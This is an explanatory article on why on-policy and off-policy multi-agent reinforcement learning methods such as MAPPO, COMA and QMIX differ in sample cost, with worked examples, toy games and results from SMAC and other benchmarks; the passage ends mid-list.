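# Sample cost of on-policy and off-policy multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how benchmarks measure it

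## What do on-policy and off-policy mean when several agents learn at once?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at the same time in one environment. Examples include robot teams and self-driving cars that share a road, though most research uses simulators and games, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

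Reinforcement learning often takes millions of simulated steps for a single task. The number depends partly on how the algorithm uses its experience. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), or one very close to it, has just produced, and then discard it. Off-policy methods keep data from earlier or different policies and learn from it repeatedly. They therefore have a reputation for sample efficiency, meaning that they need few steps in the environment to reach a given performance. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented this as one advantage of their off-policy method, QMIX. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, suspected that the belief that off-policy methods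 are more sample-efficient had kept researchers from using PPO, the best-known on-policy method, for teams of agents.

### One battle, eight agents

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the 3s5z battle, three Stalkers (which shoot) and five Zealots (which fight at close quarters) face an identical army controlled by the game's built-in script. Each of the eight friendly units is a separate agent. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules and supplies most of the vocabulary that the subject needs.

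The state gives the position, health and shield of every unit on the map, and how soon the friendly units can attack again. During play, each unit receives only an observation, which covers what lies within a fixed radius around it, so it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. At every step, each living unit moves in one of four directions, stops, or attacks a particular enemy within range. Dead units can only do nothing. With eight enemies, that makes 14 possible actions per unit, including doing nothing. The joint action is the set of choices made by all eight friendly units, so there are 14^8, or about 1.5 billion, possible joint actions.

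The whole team receives one reward per step. It grows with the damage dealt, with a bonus of 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and SMAC rescales the total so that a perfect battle earns about 20. An episode is one battle. It ends when either army is dead or when time runs out, which counts as a defeat. A policy turns one agent's history of observations and actions into its next action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training aims at policies with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 per step.

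### One training cycle of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO for a single agent (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). PPO trains a policy network and a value function V, which estimates the expected return from a given situation.

At the start of a cycle, the algorithm runs the current policy in several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps. It records each agent's observations and actions, the rewards that followed, and the probability the policy gave each chosen action.

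Next the algorithm estimates an advantage A for each recorded action, that is, how much better things went than the value function had expected. The basic ingredient is the one-step surprise:

δ = r + γ V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Suppose V is 6 for both the current and the next situation, the step's reward is 0.5, and γ is 0.99. Then δ = 0.5 + 0.99 × 6 − 6 = 0.44, so the action did slightly better than expected. The usual estimate of A adds the δ values of the following steps to this one, each with a smaller weight than the one before.

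Then comes the update. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO minimises this loss:

PPO loss = − average of min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2 if ε is 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose "attack the nearest Zealot" with probability 0.2 and the advantage was 0.44. Raising the probability to 0.24 brings ρ to 1.2 and improves the loss. Raising it to 0.3 brings ρ to 1.5, but the clipped term stays at 1.2 × 0.44, so the loss doesn't improve any further. Likewise, if the advantage is negative, lowering ρ below 0.8 brings no further improvement. When an update has moved the policy the wrong way, for instance by making a bad action more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still reverse the change.

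Two other terms usually accompany this one. The first trains the value function by squared error against the observed returns, and the second is a small bonus for randomness that keeps the policy exploring. The multi-agent version that Yu and colleagues used averages over every step in the batch and over all n agents.

The algorithm makes several passes, called epochs, over the batch, then deletes it and collects a new one with the updated policy. The clip makes these repeated passes workable. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result earned 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same procedure without any clip or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random.

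### One training cycle of Q-learning with a replay buffer

Q-learning learns a function Q(h, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a after history h and acting as well as possible from then on. The agent has no separate policy network. It normally takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally takes a random one to explore.

Samvelyan and colleagues gave exact settings for the cycle in their 2019 experiments. The agents play one episode and add it to a replay buffer, a store that holds the latest 5,000 episodes. The algorithm then draws 32 episodes from the buffer at random and takes a single gradient step on them. The oldest episode drops out when a new one arrives, and the cycle repeats. For each step in the drawn episodes the loss compares the current estimate with a target y:

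Q-learning loss = average of ( y − Q(h, a) )², where y = r + γ × the highest Q′(h′, a′) over all next actions a′

h′ is the history one step later, and Q′ is the target network, a frozen copy of the network that the algorithm refreshed every 200 episodes to keep the target from shifting at each update. If the reward is 0.5 and the best next action has a value of 6, y is 6.44. A current estimate of 6 is then 0.44 too low, and the gradient step raises it slightly.

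Old data remains usable because the target doesn't depend on which policy the agents were following when they collected it. The target combines the recorded outcome of an action with a maximum over next actions, which comes from the recent network. With several learners, the target is less independent of the old policies, because the outcome of an agent's action depended partly on its teammates' old behaviour.

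The maximum is hard to compute for a team, because 3s5z has 1.5 billion joint actions to compare. Value decomposition avoids this search by building the team's value from one value per agent. VDN adds the eight agents' values. QMIX combines them in a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Under either rule, the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action, so the algorithm compares only 8 × 14 = 112 values. The loss has the same form as before, with the team value replacing Q.

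### A difference of degree

After its first gradient step on a batch, PPO is training on data from a policy slightly different from the current one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that PPO applies an off-policy correction, the ratio ρ, to reuse samples, though it keeps no replay buffer. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative, is strictly on-policy because it makes a single pass over each batch.

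Reuse, the average number of times each collected sample enters a gradient update, can be used to compare the methods. In the 2019 SMAC experiments, the on-policy method COMA updated its policies once on each batch of eight episodes, so reuse was 1. Yu and colleagues ran PPO for 5 to 15 epochs, for a reuse of 5 to 15, and stopped there for reasons related to how agents disturb one another's learning. For Q-learning with the settings above, an episode stays in the buffer while 5,000 new ones arrive, and each arrival triggers an update on 32 of the 5,000 stored episodes, so each episode enters 32 updates on average.

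By that count, PPO at 15 epochs is about halfway between COMA and QMIX. PPO and QMIX differ more in the age of their data. PPO's batch comes from the policy of a few gradient steps ago, whereas an episode from QMIX's replay buffer is on average about 2,500 episodes old.

### Sharing information, sharing networks

In a simulator, agents can be trained using the full state and every agent's observations and actions, even if each agent must later act on its own observations alone. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative tasks. QMIX gives the state to its mixing network, which the agents can discard after training. MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, gives global information to the value function, which is also needed only for training. IPPO trains each agent separately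 with PPO, using a value function that takes only local observations as input.

The table lists the main algorithms with their classifications from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020). A critic is a value function that helps train a policy.

| Algorithm | Data use | What it learns | Central information in training |
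|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Off-policy | A Q-function for each agent, independently | No |
| VDN | Off-policy | A team value that is the sum of the agents' values | Yes |
| QMIX | Off-policy | A team value from a mixing network | Yes |
| MADDPG | Off-policy | A policy per agent, with critics that see all observations and actions | Yes |
| IA2C | On-policy | A policy and a critic for each agent, one pass per batch | No |
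| MAA2C | On-policy | As IA2C, but the critic sees the full state | Yes |
| COMA | On-policy | A policy per agent, with a critic that compares each action with the agent's average alternative | Yes |
| IPPO | On-policy | As IA2C, but with the clipped loss and several epochs | No |
| MAPPO | On-policy | As IPPO, but the critic sees global information | Yes |

MADDPG shows that off-policy learning does not require choosing actions by their Q-values: it trains explicit policies, and does so from a replay buffer.

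The last column depends on how one defines centralised training. Amato (2024), *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and counts IPPO as centralised training whenever its agents share a network. Such parameter sharing is common. All agents use the same weights, which are trained on every agent's experience, and each agent's identity is an extra input so that the agents can still behave differently.

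The gain from sharing can be large. In 2021 Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO with and without sharing on ten SMAC battles, and the shared version had the higher median win rate in all ten. It won 96.9% of test battles against 80.4% on 3s5z, and 90.6% against 13.0% on MMM2, a harder battle with ten agents of three types. On the easy 1c3s5z the two were almost level, at 100% and 99.1%. Papoudakis and colleagues also found higher average returns with sharing everywhere except in simple matrix games, though the differences did not look statistically significant from the averages alone. They also warn that a single network can become a bottleneck when agents are of different types.

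### Units of cost

Researchers most often count environment steps. In one environment step, the simulated world advances once and every agent acts once. An agent sample is one agent's observation, action and reward at one step. When the eight units of 3s5z play for one million environment steps, they produce eight million agent samples. If the agents share parameters, a single network trains on all eight million samples; otherwise, each agent's own network trains on one million.

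Eight million somewhat overstates the information collected, because the eight samples from one step describe the same moment of a battle and carry the same team reward. Some also come from dead units, which have no choice to make. Yu and colleagues report that an agent is dead in about 20% of steps on most SMAC battles, which would leave about 6.4 million samples in which the agent has a choice. They also define PPO's batch size in environment steps, so a batch of the same stated size holds more training data when the team is larger.

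Algorithms that use the same number of environment steps can take different numbers of gradient steps. Suppose that battles last 50 steps, so a million environment steps make 20,000 battles. Q-learning with the 2019 settings takes 20,000 gradient steps, each on 32 battles. PPO with an unsplit batch of 10,000 environment steps and 10 epochs takes 1,000 gradient steps, each on the whole batch. In total, Q-learning passes 32 million steps' worth of data through its networks and PPO passes 10 million.

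Wall-clock time is how long training takes on stated hardware. It depends on the simulator as much as on the algorithm. A vectorised environment, which runs many copies of the simulator in parallel, can shorten it without reducing the number of environment steps. Samvelyan and colleagues reported 8 to 16 hours for each SMAC run on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Processor hours are wall-clock time multiplied by the number of processor cores in use. Papoudakis and colleagues gave each SMAC run five cores, so each hour of training used five core-hours. Their whole study used 138,916 processor hours, nearly sixteen years on one core, excluding the search for good settings.

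### The test environments

A handful of environments recur throughout the research on sample cost.

- SMAC has 14 StarCraft II battles, which *SMACv2* (2022) sorts into even fights, fights against a larger army, and fights that call for one particular trick.
- SMACv2 is the successor to SMAC, with unit types and starting positions that vary at random from battle to battle.
- SMAX, part of the *JaxMARL* (2023) software library, imitates SMAC's battles without the StarCraft II game engine and runs on a graphics processor.
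- MPE, the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, has two or three agents move about a flat square on tasks such as covering all the landmarks.
- LBF, or Level-Based Foraging, scatters food over a grid, and agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's own.
- RWARE, the Multi-Robot Warehouse, has robots fetch requested shelves, with no reward until a shelf arrives.
- Google Research Football asks a team of agents to score against scripted opponents in short set scenarios.
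- Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards but their own; they take turns, so one step yields one decision and not one per agent.
- Overcooked puts cooks in a cramped shared kitchen, where they have to prepare and serve dishes without getting in each other's way.

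## Why does PPO need so much fresh data when there are many agents?

PPO discards each batch of experience after a few passes, so every improvement to the policy requires new environment steps. Training a team takes even more steps because PPO can make fewer passes over each batch before results get worse. It also needs larger batches, because an agent's reward depends on what its teammates happened to do as well as on its own action.

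### Discarded data

PPO estimates its gradient by averaging over recorded steps, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. This average is only right for the current policies if the data come from them, because older policies reached different situations and chose actions in different proportions. The ratio ρ corrects for the change in the agent's own probability of taking the recorded action, but not for changes in the situations the team reaches or in its teammates' choices. The resulting errors are small after a few gradient steps but grow as the policies change, so PPO soon needs a new batch.

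Reuse follows directly from an algorithm's settings:

reuse = (batch size × number of updates) / samples collected

Batch size here means the number of samples in one gradient step. For SMAC, Yu and colleagues ran eight copies of the game for 400 steps each, or 3,200 environment steps per cycle. Five epochs, each using all 3,200 steps in a single update, give five updates, so reuse is (3,200 × 5) / 3,200 = 5. Splitting the data into four mini-batches would give 20 updates of 800 steps each, and reuse would still be 5.

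QMIX trained on its usual 32 stored episodes for each new one, so the formula gives (32 × 1) / 1 = 32. The size of the replay buffer cancels out because an episode stays longer in a larger buffer but the algorithm samples it less often.

| Algorithm and task | Fresh data per cycle | Gradient steps per cycle | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA, SMAC | 8 episodes | 1 for the policies | 1 |
| MAPPO, most of the hardest SMAC maps | 3,200 steps | 5 | 5 |
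| MAPPO, easy SMAC maps | 3,200 steps | 15 | 15 |
| MAPPO, Google Research Football | 10,000 or 50,000 steps | 30, each on half the batch | 15 |
| QMIX, SMAC | 1 episode | 1, on 32 stored episodes | 32 |

On SMAC, QMIX trains on each sample 2.1 to 6.4 times as often as MAPPO does. Passes over the same data are not equally useful, so PPO does not necessarily need proportionally more environment steps. In practice, MAPPO matched QMIX on most SMAC maps with the same number of steps.

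### Limits on reuse

Discarding data is only part of the problem, since otherwise training on each batch for more epochs would solve it. When a single agent controls a simulated robot, researchers commonly split a large batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and train for tens of epochs. In 2021, Yu and colleagues tested how well this practice works for teams of agents by changing one MAPPO setting at a time.

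On the SMAC maps tested, MAPPO performed well with 5 or 10 epochs. With 15, it converged to worse policies and did particularly badly on MMM2 and corridor, two of the hardest maps. In Reference and Comm, the two simplest MPE tasks, every setting reached the same final performance, and 15 epochs got there faster. In Spread, an MPE task where the agents have to cover all the landmarks, fewer epochs worked better.

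"The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games" tested MAPPO on SMAC using one, two and four mini-batches per batch. With four, MAPPO failed to solve any of the selected maps, while leaving the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. The paper recommends using at most 10 epochs on difficult tasks and 15 on easy ones, and avoiding mini-batches. This advice isn't universal, since the paper used 15 epochs and two mini-batches for every Google Research Football scenario.

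The MAPPO experiments also varied the batch size on SMAC and football, recording the final win rate and the number of environment steps needed to reach a win rate of 80% or 90% on SMAC and 60% in football. In nearly all cases, final performance was poor below a critical batch size, while extra data beyond that size often brought no further improvement and sometimes meant MAPPO needed more steps to reach the same win rate. PPO therefore needs a minimum amount of fresh data per cycle, and it can take only a handful of gradient steps before it needs the same amount again.

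Yu and colleagues suggested that non-stationarity explains the limit on epochs. Each agent learns while its teammates' policies are also changing, and using fewer epochs makes those changes smaller from one batch to the next. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

Small changes to each agent's policy can multiply into a large change in the team's joint policy. With ε at 0.2, an agent can make an action about 1.2 times as likely before the clip removes any benefit from going further. If all eight agents in 3s5z move that far, the probability of a joint action rises by a factor of 1.2^8, or about 4.3. With 27 agents, the factor is about 137. Each agent's ratio is still only 1.2, so the clip doesn't account for this combined change. With ε at 0.05, the factors are only about 1.5 and 3.7.

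The clipping experiments are consistent with this. With a clip value of 0.05, MAPPO learned more slowly on several maps, but its final performance was consistently high and varied less between runs. Values of 0.2 and above often gave worse results. Yu and colleagues advised staying below 0.2, although the settings they chose used exactly 0.2 on 19 of the 22 maps they list.

The number of agents alone doesn't determine how much PPO can reuse its data. The chosen setting was 5 epochs on 2c_vs_64zg, which has two learning agents, and 10 epochs on 25m, which has 25.

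Another possible cause is overfitting, in which the networks adapt to chance patterns in one batch. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, named it as the risk of reusing data too often. They described OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that learned with PPO, mostly by playing against itself, and beat the world champions at the computer game Dota 2 in April 2019. In small-scale experiments on early training, using each sample two or three times could double the number of updates needed to reach a given skill rating. Using each sample eight times could prevent the agents from learning to play competently at all. The final system aimed to use each sample about once.

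With a fixed batch size, a reuse of 2 to 3 means collecting a half to a third as much data per update. But with that slowdown, training took twice as many updates, so reuse saved at most a third of the data overall. The limit on reuse was much tighter than on SMAC, but the two set-ups differ in many ways. OpenAI Five's opponents were also learning, its batches held up to about 3 million steps, and its training machines drew data from a buffer while the games were still running.

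Berner and colleagues also found that increasing the batch from 123,000 to 983,000 steps cut the number of updates needed to reach a given rating by a factor of 2.5. Each update used eight times as much data, so the larger batch needed about 3.2 times as many samples in total.

### Noise from teammates

Large batches help because a single step carries little information about any one agent. A small game shows how little.

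Suppose n agents each choose +1 or −1 once, with equal probability, and the team's reward R is the sum of their choices. Every agent should learn to choose +1. Agent 1 has one adjustable parameter, θ, and chooses +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ is 0.

The standard estimate of the policy gradient, the score-function estimate, multiplies the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action. At θ = 0 that derivative is +1/2 for the choice +1 and −1/2 for −1. If a is agent 1's choice, the derivative is a/2. Let S be the sum of the teammates' choices, so that R = a + S. One play of the game then gives the estimate

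g = R × a/2 = (a + S) × a/2 = 1/2 + aS/2

since a² is always 1. S is zero on average and independent of a, so the mean of g is 1/2, which is the correct gradient. The term aS/2 is pure noise from the teammates. Each teammate adds 1 to the variance of S, so the variance of g is (n − 1)/4.

With n agents, averaging over N plays gives a standard error of √((n − 1)/(4N)). For this to be 10% of the mean, or 0.05, N must be 100(n − 1). Two agents need 100 plays, eight need 700 and 27 need 2,600. A single agent needs only one play, because its estimate is always exactly 1/2.

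With eight agents, a single play gives each agent little information about whether its own choice was good. Suppose agent 1 correctly chooses +1, but five of its seven teammates choose −1. The reward is −2 and agent 1's gradient estimate is −1, so the update makes the right choice less likely. The estimate has the wrong sign in about 23% of plays and is zero in another 27%.

PPO subtracts a value function to reduce noise, but that doesn't help in this game. The game has only one state, so the value function is a single number, and the correct number is 0. Subtracting 0 changes nothing, and subtracting any other number b raises the variance to (n − 1 + b²)/4. MAPPO has the same limitation because its value function takes global information about the state as input, but not the teammates' actions at that step.

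A baseline is any quantity that an algorithm subtracts from the return without changing the average gradient. It may depend on the teammates' actions, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's own. The natural choice here is S, the expected reward given the teammates' actions. The estimate becomes (R − S) × a/2 = a²/2 = 1/2 in every play, so one play is enough for a team of any size.

Parameter sharing also changes the result. If all n agents share one θ and average their estimates, the average is R²/(2n), which still has mean 1/2. Its variance is (n − 1)/(2n), which never exceeds 1/2, so 200 plays are enough for any n. Sharing works here because all the agents face the same choice and need the same answer. In a battle where Stalkers and Zealots have different jobs, one agent's experience is less useful for learning what another should do.

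### The general result, and why COMA still struggled

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version of the example. They compared two estimates of one agent's gradient. The centralised estimate multiplies the log-probability derivative by the value of the whole joint action, as g does above. The decentralised estimate uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over everything its teammates might do. Both have the same mean, and their variances satisfy

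variance(centralised) − variance(decentralised) ≤ (n − 1) × (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

B is the largest possible size of the agent's log-probability derivative. ε is the largest difference that any one agent's action can make to the return, compared with that agent's average action while the others' actions stay fixed. It is unrelated to the ε in PPO's clip. In the game above, B is 1/2, ε is 1, and γ is 0 because there is only one step, so the limit is (n − 1)/4, which equals the variance of g. In longer tasks with γ at 0.99, the last factor multiplies the limit by about 50.

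The formula gives an upper limit on the noise, so the noise need not grow with every added agent. A sharper version of the theorem sums a separate ε² for each teammate, and a teammate whose actions hardly affect the outcome adds almost nothing. The theorem also assumes exact value functions. In practice, a decentralised value function has to learn the average over teammates' behaviour from the same noisy data, so part of the problem moves into training the value function.

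COMA uses the same kind of baseline that solved the example. Its critic estimates the value of the joint action, and COMA subtracts the average value over the agent's own alternative actions, holding the teammates' actions fixed. Kuba and colleagues proved that this removes n from the limit, which becomes (εB)² / (1 − γ²), where ε is the agent's own. However, COMA did so badly on the harder SMAC maps that Kuba and colleagues tested their improvement to it only on easy ones.

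Part of the reason is that noise from the agent's own choices remains, and it can be large when a single agent can rescue its teammates from a mistake. Kuba and colleagues illustrated this with three actions that have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is the probability-weighted average of the values, 11.7. Rare actions produce the largest derivatives, so the baseline that minimizes variance gives them more weight. Here it is about 43.7, and it reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673.

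They added this optimal baseline to a multi-agent PPO and ran five seeds per task. On SMAC with 27 agents, the size of the gradient varied about 40% less from update to update. On one difficult map, the win rate rose from zero to 90%. The zero is not typical of a well-tuned MAPPO, because for a fair comparison neither version used PPO's usual advantage estimate, which relies on a state value function.

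*Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Vasilev, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reports two faults in COMA itself. First, the critic's inputs include the agent's own observation and identity, so two agents can get different values for the same joint action and push their shared network in opposite directions. Second, when trained on eight episodes of 128 steps, the critic takes 128 separate gradient steps, each on only eight environment steps.

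They fixed both and compared the variants on all 14 SMAC battles with four seeds each. Training the critic on the whole batch helped, especially when combined with their method of reusing recent data. Correcting the critic's inputs helped less than they had expected. With all the changes, COMA's average win rate more than tripled.

CentralV, a simpler relative of MAA2C, often did better still. Its value function depends on the state, and it has no baseline for teammates' actions. Vasilev and colleagues suggested that a critic of the joint action may be harder to learn, since the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also concluded that working out each agent's contribution may not matter much on SMAC, and MAPPO's good results there are consistent with this. The noise in the example is real, but removing it requires a critic that is accurate about joint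 actions, and an on-policy method has to train that critic on the same scarce data.

### Making on-policy learning cheaper

Researchers have tried to get more out of each sample without going as far as QMIX's buffer of 5,000 episodes.

Vasilev and colleagues trained semi-on-policy, using a small rolling buffer of the latest 8 or 32 episodes. Each cycle, the algorithm trains on the entire buffer, deletes the oldest episode and plays a new one. With a 32-episode buffer, each episode is used 32 times, as in QMIX, but is never more than 31 episodes old. The method does not correct for the age of the data, so it relies on the policies changing only slightly over that time.

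CentralV and the repaired COMA consistently did better with the rolling buffer than with purely on-policy batches of the same size. By design, each update with the buffer needed one new episode, while the on-policy version needed eight. This does not amount to an eightfold saving over a whole run, and Vasilev and colleagues reported win rates, not how many steps each version took to reach a given result. QMIX still had the highest average over the 14 battles, though it failed on one that every policy-gradient method in the comparison solved.

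Reusing data 32 times seems to contradict MAPPO's limit of 5 to 15 epochs. MAPPO takes all its steps on one fixed batch, while the rolling buffer receives fresh data after every step, which may explain the difference. Vasilev and colleagues still warned that sudden large policy changes made their training unstable. They proposed a stricter version that deletes episodes from policies too unlike the current one, but left testing it to later work.

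An agent can learn from its teammates' samples as well as its own. MAPPO with parameter sharing uses all agents' samples equally. HAPPO, a variant in which agents have separate networks and update them one after another, trains each agent only on its own samples. *Off-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method between these two. An agent uses a teammate's experience only if their policies are similar enough, and a separate setting controls how much weight the agent gives to its own experience.

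In a maze where two agents needed different routes, a very strict similarity threshold slowed learning because the agents learned almost entirely from their own experience. A moderate threshold sped up learning, and a very loose one could make the results worse.

The table gives scores from Google Research Football after equal numbers of environment steps, averaged over five seeds. OAPPO and OATRPO are the two versions of the new method, and OATRPO enforces its limit on policy changes more strictly.

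| Scenario | Steps | MAPPO | HAPPO | OAPPO | OATRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 5 million | 93.8 | 89.8 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
| Easy counterattack | 10 million | 59.7 | 25.8 | 88.1 | 94.9 |
| Hard counterattack | 15 million | 58.5 | 13.5 | 62.5 | 89.1 |

The gain is large on the counterattacks and close to zero on the simple scenario. OAPPO's lead over MAPPO on the hard counterattack is small compared with MAPPO's standard deviation of 16.6. Chen and colleagues didn't report how many fewer steps their method needs to reach a fixed score.

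The third approach, **adaptive sampling**, changes how the agents collect data so that a small batch represents the current policies more accurately. It began in single-agent reinforcement learning. If a policy chooses two actions with equal probability, ten visits to a situation should give five of each, but chance may give four of one and six of the other. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) proposed steering the agent towards whichever action it has taken too rarely. The agent departs from its policy while collecting data, but the finished batch matches that policy better than an ordinarily sampled batch would.

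When several agents learn together, a batch of data can mislead them even if each agent has balanced its own actions. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) shows this with a two-player game. If both players choose A, each earns 12. If both choose B, each earns 2. If they differ, the one who chose A earns 0 and the one who chose B earns 6. When both choose at random, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so both should move towards A. But suppose the choices in four plays are A and B, B and A, A and B, B and A. Each player has tried each action twice, yet A has always earned 0 and B has always earned 6, so both move towards B. When both choose at random, about 32% of four-play batches contain no play in which both choose A.

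The CoSER method collects the data with a central policy. This policy starts identical to the agents' combined policies, and a neural network then repeatedly adjusts it to make under-represented joint actions more likely. The agents train on the resulting batch with ordinary MAPPO and still act separately afterwards.

With the agents' policies held fixed, CoSER needed 30% to 50% fewer samples than ordinary sampling to represent them equally well. During training, it raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a boulder-pushing game and 10 in LBF, averaged over 100 seeds. A version in which each agent balanced only its own actions helped slightly in LBF, made no difference in the boulder game and lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world.

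The 30% to 50% saving applies to the accuracy of the data, and Corrado and Hanna did not measure an equal saving in training steps. They used small games, and in some they rescaled the rewards so that the true gradient favoured cooperation from the start. The central policy needs an output for every joint action, which would be 1.5 billion outputs for 3s5z. For larger teams, they suggest splitting the policy into parts that each cover a few agents. CoSER also depends on returning to similar situations within one batch, so it gains little over ordinary sampling when batches are small.

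## Why does replaying old data help less when there are many agents?

For a single agent, a replay buffer is the standard way to save environment steps. According to *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the buffer also steadies learning because its contents change slowly. Old data stay valid as long as the environment has not changed.

When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes its teammates, whose behavior changes as they learn. On SMAC, QMIX reuses its data far more than MAPPO does, yet the two need similar numbers of environment steps on most maps. Much of the extra reuse doesn't help, partly because stored data go out of date and partly because no buffer can cover every combination of actions a team can take.

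### How a correct record becomes misleading

Rashid and colleagues use a small game to illustrate the limits of QMIX, and it also shows how data become outdated. Two agents each choose A or B once, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 1 | 8 |

Suppose agent 1 uses independent Q-learning (IQL), so it learns one value for each of its own actions and ignores what the partner did. Early in training the partner always chooses A, so agent 1's records show that A pays 2 and B pays 1. Then the partner switches to B for good. Now A pays 1 and B pays 8. If 90% of the buffer dates from before the switch, and agent 1 has tried both actions equally often throughout, replay gives these values:

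Q(A) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

Q(B) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7

Agent 1 therefore keeps choosing A and earns 1 per play when it could earn 8. Its estimate for B overtakes its estimate for A only once new samples make up more than an eighth of the buffer, which takes 625 episodes with a buffer of 5,000. By then the partner may have gone back to A, because it earned only 1 from B while agent 1 was still choosing A. A learner without a buffer would have learned that B was better as soon as it had fresh samples of both actions.

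### Importance weights and fingerprints

In 2017, researchers who trained several deep Q-learners together tended to use a short replay buffer or none. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli et al., 2017) proposed two ways to keep a long buffer.

The first is an importance weight on each stored sample:

weight = probability that the teammates would now take their recorded actions / probability that they took them at the time

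In the game above, every sample in which the partner chose A gets a weight of 0 after the switch, so the stale data drop out of the loss. Real policies shift less completely. If the partner goes from choosing A 90% of the time to 10%, samples with A get a weight of 1/9 and samples with B get 9. The ratios multiply across teammates, so four teammates who all shift this way can produce a weight of 6,561, and a few samples then dominate the update. Foerster and colleagues kept the weights between 0.01 and 2 and rescaled them by the number of agents. The correction is exact only if every agent sees the full state.

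The second remedy is a fingerprint, a small extra input that indicates when in training a sample was collected. Ideally, each agent's Q-function would take its teammates' policies as input, but those are whole neural networks. The buffer only contains samples from policies the teammates passed through during training, and these policies lie along a single path. The training iteration and the exploration rate (the share of random actions at the time) are therefore enough to locate a sample on that path. The Q-function can then learn that B was a poor choice at iteration 200 and a good one at iteration 2,000.

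Foerster and colleagues tested importance weights and fingerprints on battles in the original StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five, over 2,500 training episodes. Plain replay beat training without a buffer in every case. Importance weights did slightly better than plain replay, but only for networks without memory. As exploration fell, most weights became tiny, so few samples contributed much to learning. Fingerprints greatly helped the networks without memory. With recurrent networks, which remember the episode so far, neither remedy helped in the smaller battle, though fingerprints still helped in the larger one. A recurrent network can partly tell when a sample was collected, since an episode full of random moves must come from early in training. Combining the two remedies gave no further improvement.

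So stale data reduced the benefit of replay but did not eliminate it, at least with up to five agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes replay as more dangerous with several agents than with one, and gives fingerprints as one remedy. A single agent has a similar problem if its environment changes over time. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) presents a method that adjusts which stored samples are replayed as the environment changes, and reports an 11.54% improvement over earlier replay methods on four simulated robot tasks.

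### Joint actions that nobody has tried

Learning a value for the joint action keeps the old data in the example from going stale, because the record "agent 1 chose B, the partner chose A, the reward was 1" stays true whatever the partner does now. But the number of joint actions is the product of the agents' action counts, so with many agents the buffer can hold only a small fraction of them.

The learning target includes the highest estimated value over all joint actions at the next step, and the team may never have tried the joint action with that estimate. The network then has to extrapolate its value from other data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in work on single agents. It is best known in offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. A single agent that keeps acting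 usually corrects the error, because it tries the overrated action and learns its actual value.

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for teams the error persists even when the agents keep collecting data. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and trying all of them in a single state by random sampling takes more than a million samples. The 3s5z battle has 1.5 billion joint actions. A buffer of 5,000 battles of 50 steps holds at most 250,000 of them, spread over many different states.

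Li and colleagues measured how often the target relied on a next state and joint action missing from the buffer. With one agent, the share soon fell to zero. It stayed higher with each added agent, and in larger teams the targets relied substantially on guesses. Li and colleagues also argue that neural networks extrapolate worse over actions than over states. Similar states have similar input numbers, but discrete actions are usually coded as separate switches, so action 3 is no closer to action 4 than to any other action.

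They split the error in a Q-function into three parts:

- the gap between the network's output and its target, because the fit is imperfect
- the error in the target itself
- the gap between the current policy's value and the best possible one.

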